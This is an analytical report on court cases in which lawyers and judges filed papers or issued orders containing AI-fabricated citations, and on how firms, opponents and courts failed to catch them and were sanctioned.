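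From July 2023 until 12 March 2025, Goldberg Segalla prohibited its lawyers from using AI without approval from the IT department and firm leadership. It then relaxed the rule and required lawyers who used AI to review the output "meticulously". The change can't explain the errors, because the firm filed two of the three faulty papers in January and February, under the stricter policy. It filed the third five days after the change, and Malaty may have drafted her part earlier.

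Malaty knew about the ban and had written about the risks of unverified AI content. The ban may have made matters worse by reassuring her colleagues. Mason told Cushing that because of the ban, he had no reason to suspect a fabricated case, although the ban had ended by the date of the motion. A ban also discourages disclosure, since a lawyer who tells a supervisor about using ChatGPT admits breaking the rules.

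The duty to review meticulously had a different weakness because it fell on the person who had chosen to trust the tool. Colleagues who did not know she had used AI could not tell whether she had done the review. The wording Cushing quoted did not require a second reader or a record of which sources the lawyer had opened.

Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld (2026), in *Verify, Guide, Train*, recommend that firms require lawyers to disclose AI use to their supervisors and periodically certify proper use. They also warn that a written policy achieves little unless the firm monitors and enforces it. Disclosure would help reviewers see where to look, but it depends on the honesty of the same lawyers who might break a ban. A certificate is even less help in checking a particular brief, because lawyers sign it only every few months. Policies may still prevent some errors, since courts never see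 the false citations that a policy stopped.

### Johnson v. Dunn: a junior lawyer trusts his supervisor

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama, a junior lawyer signed false citations that a senior lawyer had added. Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending a former head of the state's prisons against a claim by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. William Cranford drafted two motions about the exchange of evidence and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, the partner Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford corrected grammar and typos in the additions, then signed and filed both motions in May 2025. Johnson's lawyers found five false citations.

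William Lunsford, who led the practice group, had not reviewed the first motion. He replied to the draft of the second within about fifteen minutes, after looking mainly at the facts and headings. He told Judge Anna Manasco that whoever added an authority was expected to verify it, and that he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's additions. Lunsford said that he and Reeves usually took citations from earlier briefs. This was fairly safe if someone had checked those briefs, but nobody had checked the citations Reeves got from ChatGPT, which looked just like citations from earlier briefs.

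Butler Snow also had a written policy that, since June 2023, had required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using AI tools for research and to verify the results by traditional methods. Lunsford had never received a request. He could have taken that as a sign that nobody was using ChatGPT, or that lawyers were using it without asking. The firm also had an AI committee and had received more than $40 million from the client since 2020 (Artigliere, 2025, *When AI Policies Fail*), so lack of money does not explain the failure to verify.

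Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. Rule 11 does not cover motions of this kind, so she relied on the court's inherent power and found their conduct tantamount to bad faith. She released the firm because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct.

The firm had also paid lawyers at Morgan Lewis for an unusually thorough search for other errors. Twenty-eight of them checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no further fabrications. Five fabrications in 2,400 citations is about 0.2%, far below the rate in Chicago. Manasco counted the clean result as a reason not to suspend the three lawyers from practice in her district, but she still removed them from the case. The 0.2% figure is not evidence that ChatGPT is reliable, because Reeves said he had used it for citations only in those two motions.

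EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* questions such sanctions and argues for a more calibrated approach. The objection is somewhat persuasive in Cranford's case, because his supervisor had given him the false citations. Manasco answered that courts had already tried fines and embarrassment, and the cases kept coming. The threat of a fine is unlikely to make a lawyer check a citation he has no reason to doubt. Removing the head of a practice group gives other supervisors a reason to find out who checks their citations.

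### Lacey v. State Farm: two firms and one unchecked outline

A similar failure to check work passed between two firms occurred in an insurance dispute in the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to his co-counsel at K&L Gates. He did not tell them how he had prepared it, and they did not ask. They put the research into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

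The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities until he tried to read them, and that he had nearly included false material in an order.

He emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not verify. Later that day, K&L Gates removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors, with a note saying the citations had been "addressed and updated". Mason made much the same mistake when he treated *Mack* as an isolated problem. An invented case most likely means that nobody checked the draft, so there is reason to doubt every other citation in it.

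Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle". He struck out the briefs, denied the plaintiff the discovery she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay the insurer $31,100. He did not penalise any individual, because the lawyers had admitted their faults fully and sincerely. Two months later, Manasco punished the lawyers and spared the firm. Both approaches have drawbacks. A firm can treat a fine as a business expense, while penalties on individuals don't change the practice group's habits unless the firm chooses to change them.

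The same question came up in 2026 at Richards Layton & Finger, another large firm. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that a Delaware judge fined one of the firm's lawyers $2,500 for failing to verify a brief that contained AI errors, but did not penalise the firm.

### When local counsel receives a brief late

US lawyers who appear in another state usually work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted there who often files the papers but may have had no part in writing them. Keckley (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

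Other courts have been less forgiving. Manasco cited a Florida ruling that sanctioned local counsel for filing a paper without checking it, although he had not helped draft it. In Pennsylvania, an out-of-state lawyer and local counsel filed eight fake citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that the citations came from a leading legal research tool. The out-of-state lawyer had to pay $4,000. Local counsel had to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

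The Delaware judge's leniency toward a lawyer who had little time and made no excuses seems fair. But if late delivery regularly protects local counsel, they have less reason to demand drafts earlier. A lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it can ask for more time or refuse to file it.

### What a named cite-checker would have changed

A firm could assign one person to open every source cited in the final draft and record that they did. No court has tested whether this reduces errors, and it might lead everyone else to check less carefully, but in these cases the others had not checked the citations anyway. Assigning someone might also have helped the supervisors legally, since Manasco criticised Lunsford for not even asking another person to verify the motions.

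At ten minutes per case, checking all 58 cases would have taken Goldberg Segalla less than ten hours, about a sixth of the time the families' lawyer later spent. A search would have exposed *Mack*, and reading the decisions on damages would have exposed several others. Assigning the checking to Malaty might have changed less, because she had already trusted ChatGPT's research, but she would at least have known that nobody else was going to check it.

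At Butler Snow, as with Feldman's brief, someone needed to check the citations after the last edit, because Reeves added the false ones to Cranford's drafts. Cranford could have looked up the five false citations in well under an hour, but he needed to know that questioning a supervisor's citations was part of his job. The firm later promised to check every authority before filing and to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even when it comes from someone senior.

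In *Lacey*, the two firms needed to agree on which of them would check the brief. K&L Gates was the obvious choice because it submitted the final version. Its checker would have found the problems before Wilner did or, at worst, checked the other 25 citations after his email.

The Delaware local counsel had little time to check the whole brief himself. If the lead lawyers had named a checker and sent that person's record with the brief, he would have known whether anyone had opened the sources, and he could have looked up a few himself before filing.

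## Withers v. City of Aberdeen: fabricated citations and the opponent's check

Opposing lawyers can catch errors that a firm's own lawyers miss. Adversarial litigation depends on this check, because each party has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and the judge can't look for all of them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute in a Mississippi federal court, lawyers on both sides cited fabricated cases and neither side pointed out the other's. The court found them, and on 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers.

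### Six false cases and no objection

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer who acted as local counsel. On 5 November 2025 the City's Texas lawyer, Kathryn Williams, asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Her brief cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, a 1971 decision that does not exist. Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, cited two nonexistent cases in her response. Williams cited three more in a separate motion about costs. One of them, *Buckner v. Walker*, had the initials SA in its docket number, as *Withers* does, so it was apparently meant to be one of Judge Aycock's own decisions.

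Aycock's court could not locate the six cases, and on 10 December she ordered the lawyers to produce copies. All four learned from that order that their filings contained false citations. Nothing in the order suggests that any of them had noticed the other side's false citations and kept quiet, though it is possible. Wilson had a clear chance to notice, since she had to answer the brief that cited *Miller*, and the City's lawyers had several chances. Withers's local counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway, later reviewed her own side's filings and found one of the invented cases in another filing, along with a fake quotation and other misstatements of law.

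The two Mississippi lawyers were probably the most likely to question an unfamiliar Mississippi case. But Ridgeway had discussed Wilson's drafts with her without checking the citations, and the City's local counsel, Mark McClinton, had let Williams put his signature on papers he hadn't read. McClinton was unlikely to catch errors in the other side's brief if he didn't read his own side's.

Aycock removed all four lawyers for their own filings. She held that they had broken Rule 11 and that Williams and Wilson, who had used AI without checking the output, had acted in bad faith. Williams first said that her research software covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, but changed her account when Aycock questioned her. Her firm's policy also required lawyers to verify the output. Wilson claimed not to know what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did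 not believe her. Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500 and barred both from her district for two years. She found the local counsel careless rather than dishonest and fined them $1,000 each, but disqualified them too because she thought no lesser sanction would deter other lawyers.

The clients lost their 23 March trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers, though Withers could represent himself instead. Aycock did not criticise either side for missing the other's false cases, although the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* lists her court among those that have faulted lawyers for this.

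Aycock called the situation unusual, and one case is not enough to tell how often it happens. If one lawyer in 20 filed unchecked AI text, and the two sides' habits were unrelated, both sides would do so in about one case in 400. If one lawyer in five did, it would be one case in 25. Cases in which both sides file unchecked text could therefore increase much faster than the share of lawyers who do so.

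The reported cases also don't show how often opponents catch false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) points out that most state trial court decisions never appear on Westlaw. A private warning that leads to a withdrawal produces no decision. Opponents do catch some false citations, as MacMull caught Feldman's and the families' lawyers caught Goldberg Segalla's. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, recalls in Law360 Pulse's *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* that opposing counsel sometimes pointed out bad citations to her.

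### Why an opponent may not look

Opposing lawyers have a reason to read the cited decisions they must answer, but much less reason to read the rest. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, the petitioner's lawyer cited two non-existent cases for the standard of review, which determines how closely appeal judges examine the decision under appeal. Nobody disputed the standard, so the government's lawyers had little to gain by looking the cases up.

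Checking that cited cases exist costs money. If a brief has 30 citations and each takes two minutes to confirm, the check takes an hour and costs $575 at the rate Failla approved for MacMull. If one brief in 50 contains an invented case, clients pay almost $29,000 for each such brief found. Much of the benefit goes to the court and to other litigants, who don't share the bill. Automated checks can cut the cost. The Seventh Circuit noted in *Dec* that lawyers can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check its citations, though this doesn't help a lawyer without a subscription.

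Disproving a fabricated case also takes longer than confirming a real one. A real case usually appears in the first search. When nothing appears, the lawyer has to rule out a mistyped number, a misspelled party or an unpublished decision that the database lacks, and then explain this to the judge. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a Texas federal judge quoted an earlier ruling's statement that careless use of AI produces legal fiction that "takes inordinately longer to respond to than to create".

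Rule 11's 21-day withdrawal period encourages quick corrections, but it also means that a client whose lawyer finds the other side's error and gets it fixed may not recover the cost of finding it.

Exposing a false case may not win the lawsuit either. Carolina Journal's *Court revives fallen tree branch lawsuit against two Raleigh employees* describes an injury claim in which a city lawyer found two fake cases in the plaintiff's 50-page appeal brief. The plaintiff's lawyer admitted the error, but the appeals court still revived the claims against two of the three employees. Such rulings may well be right on the merits, but they give opponents less tactical reason to check citations.

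A side that uses AI itself may be even less likely to notice an opponent's fabricated citations. A lawyer could ask an AI tool to summarise the opponent's brief and draft the answer without opening any of the cited decisions, and the tool might well draft a rebuttal to an invented case as though it were real. A lawyer who knows her own brief is unchecked also has a reason not to challenge the other side's citations. There is no evidence that either happened in *Withers*. The simpler explanation is that lawyers who didn't check their own citations didn't check their opponent's either.

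### What courts now expect of the other side

In *Elizondo*, an employment case from July 2025, the plaintiff's lawyer answered a motion to dismiss with four badly miscited cases and misstated their holdings. The only accurate citation in his brief was one the City of Laredo had cited in its motion. The judge fined him $2,500 and remarked that the City could have flagged the errors in a reply. She did not consider this oversight sanctionable, but wrote that she "expects all parties to assist" by alerting the court to such errors.

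Two months later, in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an opponent's failure to notice fabricated quotations contributed to a financial loss. A leasing agent had appealed after losing a claim against the owners of two properties. Her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, 21 of them fabricated. He attributed most of the fabricated quotations to real decisions, so anyone who opened those decisions could have seen the problem. He attributed one, about repeated motions for summary judgment, to a case that never mentions summary judgment. But a California Supreme Court decision settled that point against his client, so her opponents could win without reading the cases he quoted.

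In *Noland*, the court fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to the court. It refused the owners' request that he pay all their legal fees because they had not alerted it to the fabrications and had not submitted a sworn statement of their fees. The court did not say whether either reason alone would have been enough, so *Noland* is weaker authority for a duty to check than some later accounts suggest. The owners still received their ordinary appeal costs, and the court said that an award to opposing counsel would be appropriate in some cases.

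Other judges have used stronger language. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court said in *Nuvola v. Wright* in November 2025 that lawyers must answer each other's arguments, "including completing a basic cite-check". The judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so, but imposed no sanction because the lawyer had cited no false cases himself. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit sanctioned neither side, but wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

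The same court addressed the subject again in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* in June 2026. About half of the cases in the petitioner's brief either did not exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the judges fined his lawyer $5,000 and, at the hearing, asked the government's lawyer whether her side should have noticed. They suggested that the government's brief would have been stronger if it had.

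UIC's account also covers *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which a woman sued a landowner and the city after tripping on a loose brick. Her appeal brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. The appeal judges asked both opponents why they had not raised the problem. The city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city. This is a sensible use of a client's money, but if the landowner's lawyer reads only the part about the landowner, nobody checks citations in the sections that concern neither defendant.

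### The cost to the innocent side

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it is "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. His concern is fair, because an AI tool can produce a false citation in seconds, and the other side's client must then pay someone to investigate it. If that client's lawyer misses it, a court may refuse to make the lawyer who filed it pay the client's fees. The lawyer responsible for the invented quotations in *Noland* avoided paying his opponents' fees partly because they had not noticed the quotations were fake. Careless lawyers may also check less if they expect their opponents to do it.

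The argument for having opponents check citations is that courts cannot do all the checking. The *Elizondo* judge described her division's docket as one of the busiest in the country, with "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. Those that both the opponent and the court miss may affect the ruling. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, argues in the ABA Journal that checking is already part of a lawyer's job, because representing a client zealously requires reading the cases the opponent relies on.

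Dawson's argument is convincing for the main authorities but much less so for minor citations to undisputed rules. Checking that every case exists costs little compared with writing a response, so it seems reasonable to expect it from lawyers who have a legal database. A full cite-check of the other side's brief is a much larger demand. Expecting the opponent to check is easiest to defend in cases like *Dec* and *Perez-Castillo*, where the opponent was the government and taxpayers would pay for the checking whether its lawyers or the court's clerks did it.

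Refusing fees is also a crude way to encourage checking. A party that never investigated the false citations has no claim to be paid for investigating them. But the owners in *Noland* also had to pay lawyers to answer an appeal that the court called frivolous, whether or not they spotted the fabrications. Awarding fees to parties that find false citations, as Failla did in *Flycatcher*, gives lawyers a reason to check without punishing a client whose lawyer did not.

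### An expectation without an enforceable duty

None of these courts fined or disciplined a lawyer solely for missing an opponent's false citation. The *Nuvola* judge came closest to declaring a duty to check, but did not enforce it. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, argue that the Seventh Circuit's remark in *Dec* may be dicta, a comment unnecessary to the decision that does not bind later courts. They also doubt that Rule 11 or its counterpart for discovery papers would support sanctions unless the opposing lawyer repeated the false cases in a signed response.

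According to UIC Law Library, the ethics rules require lawyers to report substantial misconduct they know about but do not require them to investigate an opponent's filings. Not checking is therefore safer in a narrow sense, because a lawyer who never opens the cited cases doesn't gain the knowledge that would trigger the duty to report.

A second California decision, *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (March 2026), had harsher consequences for the client, but it rested on what his own lawyer had filed. In a dispute over custody of a dog, Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter, and Torres's lawyer then included them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeal court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that Torres had forfeited the right to complain because his lawyer had drafted the order and never objected. This is an ordinary application of the rule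 that lawyers must verify their own papers, and does not establish a duty to check papers they merely receive.

For now, a lawyer who does not check an opponent's citations may be publicly rebuked and, in some cases, may lose the client's chance of recovering fees. *AI Hallucinations in Court*, a guide by the legal software company Clio, advises lawyers who find a false citation to tell the other side first and keep the email in case they later ask for fees. The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*, in which opposing counsel warned the lawyers who had filed false citations, and those lawyers told the court about the errors themselves. A private warning is not enough if the other side does nothing, as MacMull found with Feldman.

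## Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch: AI errors in a judge's own order

When the opponent misses a false citation, only the judge and the judge's staff can stop it from affecting a ruling. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the false material came from the judge's own staff. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law in an order that a law clerk had drafted with the help of AI. The order listed plaintiffs who had never sued and quoted words that are not in the law. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction that followed and reassigned the case to a different judge.

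### The restraining order and its replacement

House Bill 1193 restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in Mississippi's public schools and universities. Among other things, it bars them from requiring diversity training or running courses or offices that promote a list of ideas about race and sex. A group of teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was vague and violated their right to free speech. On 20 July Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until a judge can hear the full arguments.

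*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors the Fifth Circuit found in the judge's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student group at Jackson State University. It attributed to the law four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in its text. It cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who are not in the record and may not exist. It also claimed, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.

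Most of these errors concern the facts of the case and the wording of the statute rather than earlier decisions, so they fall outside the five kinds that Liu and colleagues describe. A clerk who looked up every cited case would still have missed them. To find them, the clerk would have had to compare the order with the complaint, the statute and the list of filings, all of which Wingate's staff could open in minutes.

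The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and removed the first version from the public docket. The state asked him to restore the original and explain the mistakes. It expected an appeal and wanted the appeal judges to have a complete record, according to *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025). Wingate refused. He called the errors "clerical" and, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, wrote that no further explanation was warranted. Later in August he issued a preliminary injunction, which would block the law until the case ended, and made the corrected restraining order part of it.

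### Wingate's explanation

On 6 October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Wingate whether AI had played a part in the order. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October, in a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Someone had then posted this early draft before it went through the usual reviews. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and accepted that checking the cases in his orders was his job.

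The letter does not fully explain the errors. If the main mistake was posting a draft instead of the final order, the replacement should have gone through those reviews, but it also cited a case that does not exist. Either the staff skipped the reviews again, or they did them and missed an error that one database search would have exposed. Wingate also said that his usual cite-checking tool includes AI and that his clerks verify its output.

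His explanation of "clerical" is not very convincing either. He said he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. Lawyers usually use the word for slips such as a wrong date. The claim about cancelled programmes was more serious, because plaintiffs seeking a restraining order must show that they face harm that a later judgment could not repair. Evidence that universities were already closing programmes would have helped them show that.

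### The false case in the corrected order

The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Virginia and neighbouring states. At the hearing on 31 August 2026, more than 13 months after the correction, the Fifth Circuit judges established that the case does not exist. Robinson (2026) points out in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the local news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025. That warning was available before Wingate issued the injunction.

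It was also available when he wrote his letter. By then he had introduced a new procedure under which his staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, which would reveal any case that does not exist. If the staff had applied the procedure to the order that prompted it, they would have caught the citation to *Cousins* in October 2025.

As in *Lacey*, the correction removed some errors and left others. People tend to complain about errors that stand out, so a correction that deals only with their complaints will tend to leave the errors that are hardest to notice. The state's lawyers could hardly miss 11 plaintiffs they had never heard of, but a school case from Norfolk looks ordinary in an order about schools.

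Correcting an order also takes more than correcting a brief, because an order records a decision. If some of the facts behind the decision turn out to be false, the judge has to ask whether the remaining facts still justify it. Wingate cut the invented facts and kept the result. He may have had good reasons, but he did not explain in the corrected order why the result still followed.

Removing the original made this harder to see. Wingate said he did not want anyone, particularly people without lawyers, to cite a flawed draft in later cases. That concern is sensible, and the docket did note the replacement. But the state had asked him to restore the original as a superseded order, which would have warned readers without hiding the text. The appeal judges called themselves "lucky" to have the first version, which they could read only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

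### What the Fifth Circuit decided

Ten days before the hearing, the court told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether the case should go to another judge. Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, report that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the order. Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, reports that one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

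McDuff may well be right, but an appeals court has no good way to find out. When a lawyer cites a fake case, the judge can explain whether it affected the ruling. Here, only Wingate and his staff knew how much the draft had influenced the decision.

Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion, and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. In extracts published in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), Smith accused Wingate of "issuing sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also criticised Wingate for insisting that the invented claims had played no part in his reasoning without explaining why he had included them.

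Smith separately disagreed with Wingate's legal reasoning. The plaintiffs had challenged whole provisions of the law rather than its application to a particular lesson or club. Under the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision, a judge hearing such a free speech challenge first works out everything the law covers, then compares its unconstitutional uses with its lawful ones. The plaintiffs win only if the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the lawful ones. According to Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, Smith found that Wingate had dismissed this test because the plaintiffs named programmes and books they thought were at risk.

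The injunction might well have been overturned even if every name and quotation in the orders had been accurate, because a judge can misapply *Moody* without AI. The reassignment is better evidence of the effect of the AI errors. An appeal court that disagrees on the law normally sends the case back to the same judge, and the Fifth Circuit describes reassignment as extraordinary. It asked whether Wingate would find it hard to set aside his earlier views, whether a new judge would preserve public confidence, and whether the benefit would justify the extra work. Smith reasoned that a judge embarrassed by the hallucinations and the legal mistakes might be tempted to prove that he had been right all along. The panel also applied a second test and found that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings", as quoted by Dechert.

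The opinion combines the two criticisms at one point, where Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. If an AI tool had done the legal analysis, that would be far more serious than a list of wrong plaintiffs, because Wingate would have delegated the judging itself. But the panel took its account of how the errors arose from Wingate's letter, which describes a clerk summarising the docket. Smith's remark is a guess, and it is a damaging thing to say about a judge without a finding to support it.

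The third judge, Catharina Haynes, did not join the criticism, but she agreed that Wingate should not keep the case. Her three-sentence concurrence, printed in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which vacated the injunction, sent the case back and ordered the reassignment. She wanted the new judge to take a fuller look at the law and make sure that teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate.

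The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. The plaintiffs could still ask for a rehearing. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the law would take effect seven days after the court denied a rehearing or the deadline to request one passed.

### Orders in New Jersey, Oklahoma and Georgia

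Judge Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an AI-assisted opinion the same month as Wingate. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations, some of them attributed to the parties, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. An intern had used generative AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). In both cases the litigants found the errors after the judge had ruled. Parties have a strong reason to read a ruling closely, so they check rulings better than they check each other's briefs, but by then the ruling is already in force.

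Dechert reports that an Oklahoma judge told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT himself for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. A judge who does the research alone has no superior to check it before an appeal, whereas a junior lawyer or clerk who relies on AI has one who may read the draft.

In two Georgia cases, false authorities got into orders by another route. Judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which saves time and is legitimate if the judge checks the draft. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the trial judge signed a draft that relied on false cases, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order.

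The stakes were higher for Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. In September 2025 Judge Jewel Scott refused her a new trial by signing an order that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had written. At the state Supreme Court the following March, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the cases cited in the order did not exist and at least five more did not support her points. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) reports that Leslie admitted using AI, apologised and withdrew nine citations. By then the citations had already helped to justify the judge's order, which only a court could change.

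Peterson said that false citations by lawyers do "relatively minimal" harm so long as judges read the cases. This somewhat understates the harm, given the bills that opponents have run up in exposing false citations. But he is right that a judge who reads the cases can prevent the worst harm. Scott apparently did not read them, and neither did the California judge who signed the order in the dog-custody dispute. A judge who signs one side's draft without reading it removes a check on that side and makes its errors part of the court's order.

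### Why a judge's error is different

A judge can reject a false statement in a brief, but the same statement in an order can decide what people may do. Wingate's orders stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law its legislature had passed, and Payne stayed in prison without a new trial. People who defy a court order risk punishment for contempt.

Other courts may also rely on the order. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases, but lawyers cite such rulings as examples, and an appeal court's published decisions do bind the courts below it. A lawyer who finds *Cousins* cited in a federal judge's order has some reason to think the case is real. Retrieval-augmented generation offers little protection against this error, because an AI research tool that searches genuine court decisions could find the false case cited in one of them.

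A judge's errors also take longer to correct than a lawyer's. An opponent can warn a lawyer privately or ask for sanctions, and Manasco disqualified the Butler Snow lawyers about two months after receiving their false citations. The Mississippi case went to a new judge 15 months after the restraining order. The losing side has to pay for an appeal, and a restraining order usually expires before an appeal court can review it. If Wingate had not gone on to issue the injunction, the Fifth Circuit might never have seen *Cousins*.

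Litigants may also hesitate to accuse the person who will decide their case, and Wingate was due to hold the trial without a jury. Mississippi's attorney general had plenty of lawyers and a law to defend, but a tenant or an injured worker might prefer not to challenge an odd quotation. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Vance and Bose that judges often do not face the same kind of accountability as lawyers, and that it comes more slowly. Federal judges hold office for life. Law360 wrote in 2025 that Wingate and Neals were unlikely to face discipline.

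Nor can a litigant sue the judge for damages. In August 2026 a man in Nevada tried this in *Phillips v. Parlade*, alleging that a state judge had relied "wholly" on AI to rule against him. He argued that a judge who hands the entire decision to a machine has not performed a judicial act, and so loses immunity from civil claims. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, holding that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function however the judge arrived at it, and that immunity covers even malicious or mistaken rulings. Nobody has established that the allegation is true, and Navarro did not need to decide whether it is.

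Phillips had a point, because people who go to court are entitled to a decision by a judge. But if immunity depended on how much thought a judge gave a ruling, every losing party could sue the judge and demand to see the drafts. Eugene Volokh notes in his account of the case for Reason that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in a disciplinary complaint. Litigants need evidence for either, but judges seldom disclose how they prepared a ruling, and the public learned about the use of Perplexity in Mississippi because a senator asked.

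### How many judges use AI

Nobody knows how many court orders contain AI errors. Charlotin's database tracks false material that parties have relied on, so it can't be used to count these orders, and most of the known ones contain obvious mistakes. *Cousins* shows that less obvious mistakes can last much longer.

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from a Northwestern University survey led by Daniel Linna and V.S. Subrahmanian. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that they randomly sampled 502 federal judges, from bankruptcy judges to appeal judges, and received 112 replies between 2 and 19 December 2025. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Almost half (45.5%) said their court's administration had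 not offered them training in AI.

The question about "at least one AI tool" is broad, so a judge who once used AI to summarise a long document counts the same as one who drafts opinions with it every day. The figure also covers the judges' own use, whereas a clerk used the tools in Mississippi and an intern used them in New Jersey. ComplexDiscovery gives the percentages for research and document review as shares of the judges who use AI. That is probably a mistake, because there would be 69 of those judges, and 15.5% of 69 is not a whole number. The percentages look more like shares of everyone who answered.

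With 112 replies, the sampling error on the main figure is about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger problem. If none of them used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely. The survey shows that at least 69 federal judges used AI by the end of 2025, and that many had received no training from their courts, but it can't establish that most federal judges use AI.

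### Rules for judges

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes the Administrative Office's description of the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions" that permit judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools. The guidance recommends that they consider whether to disclose their use. Courts have been firmer with lawyers, and by ComplexDiscovery's count, more than 300 federal and state judges required some disclosure about AI in court filings by spring 2026.

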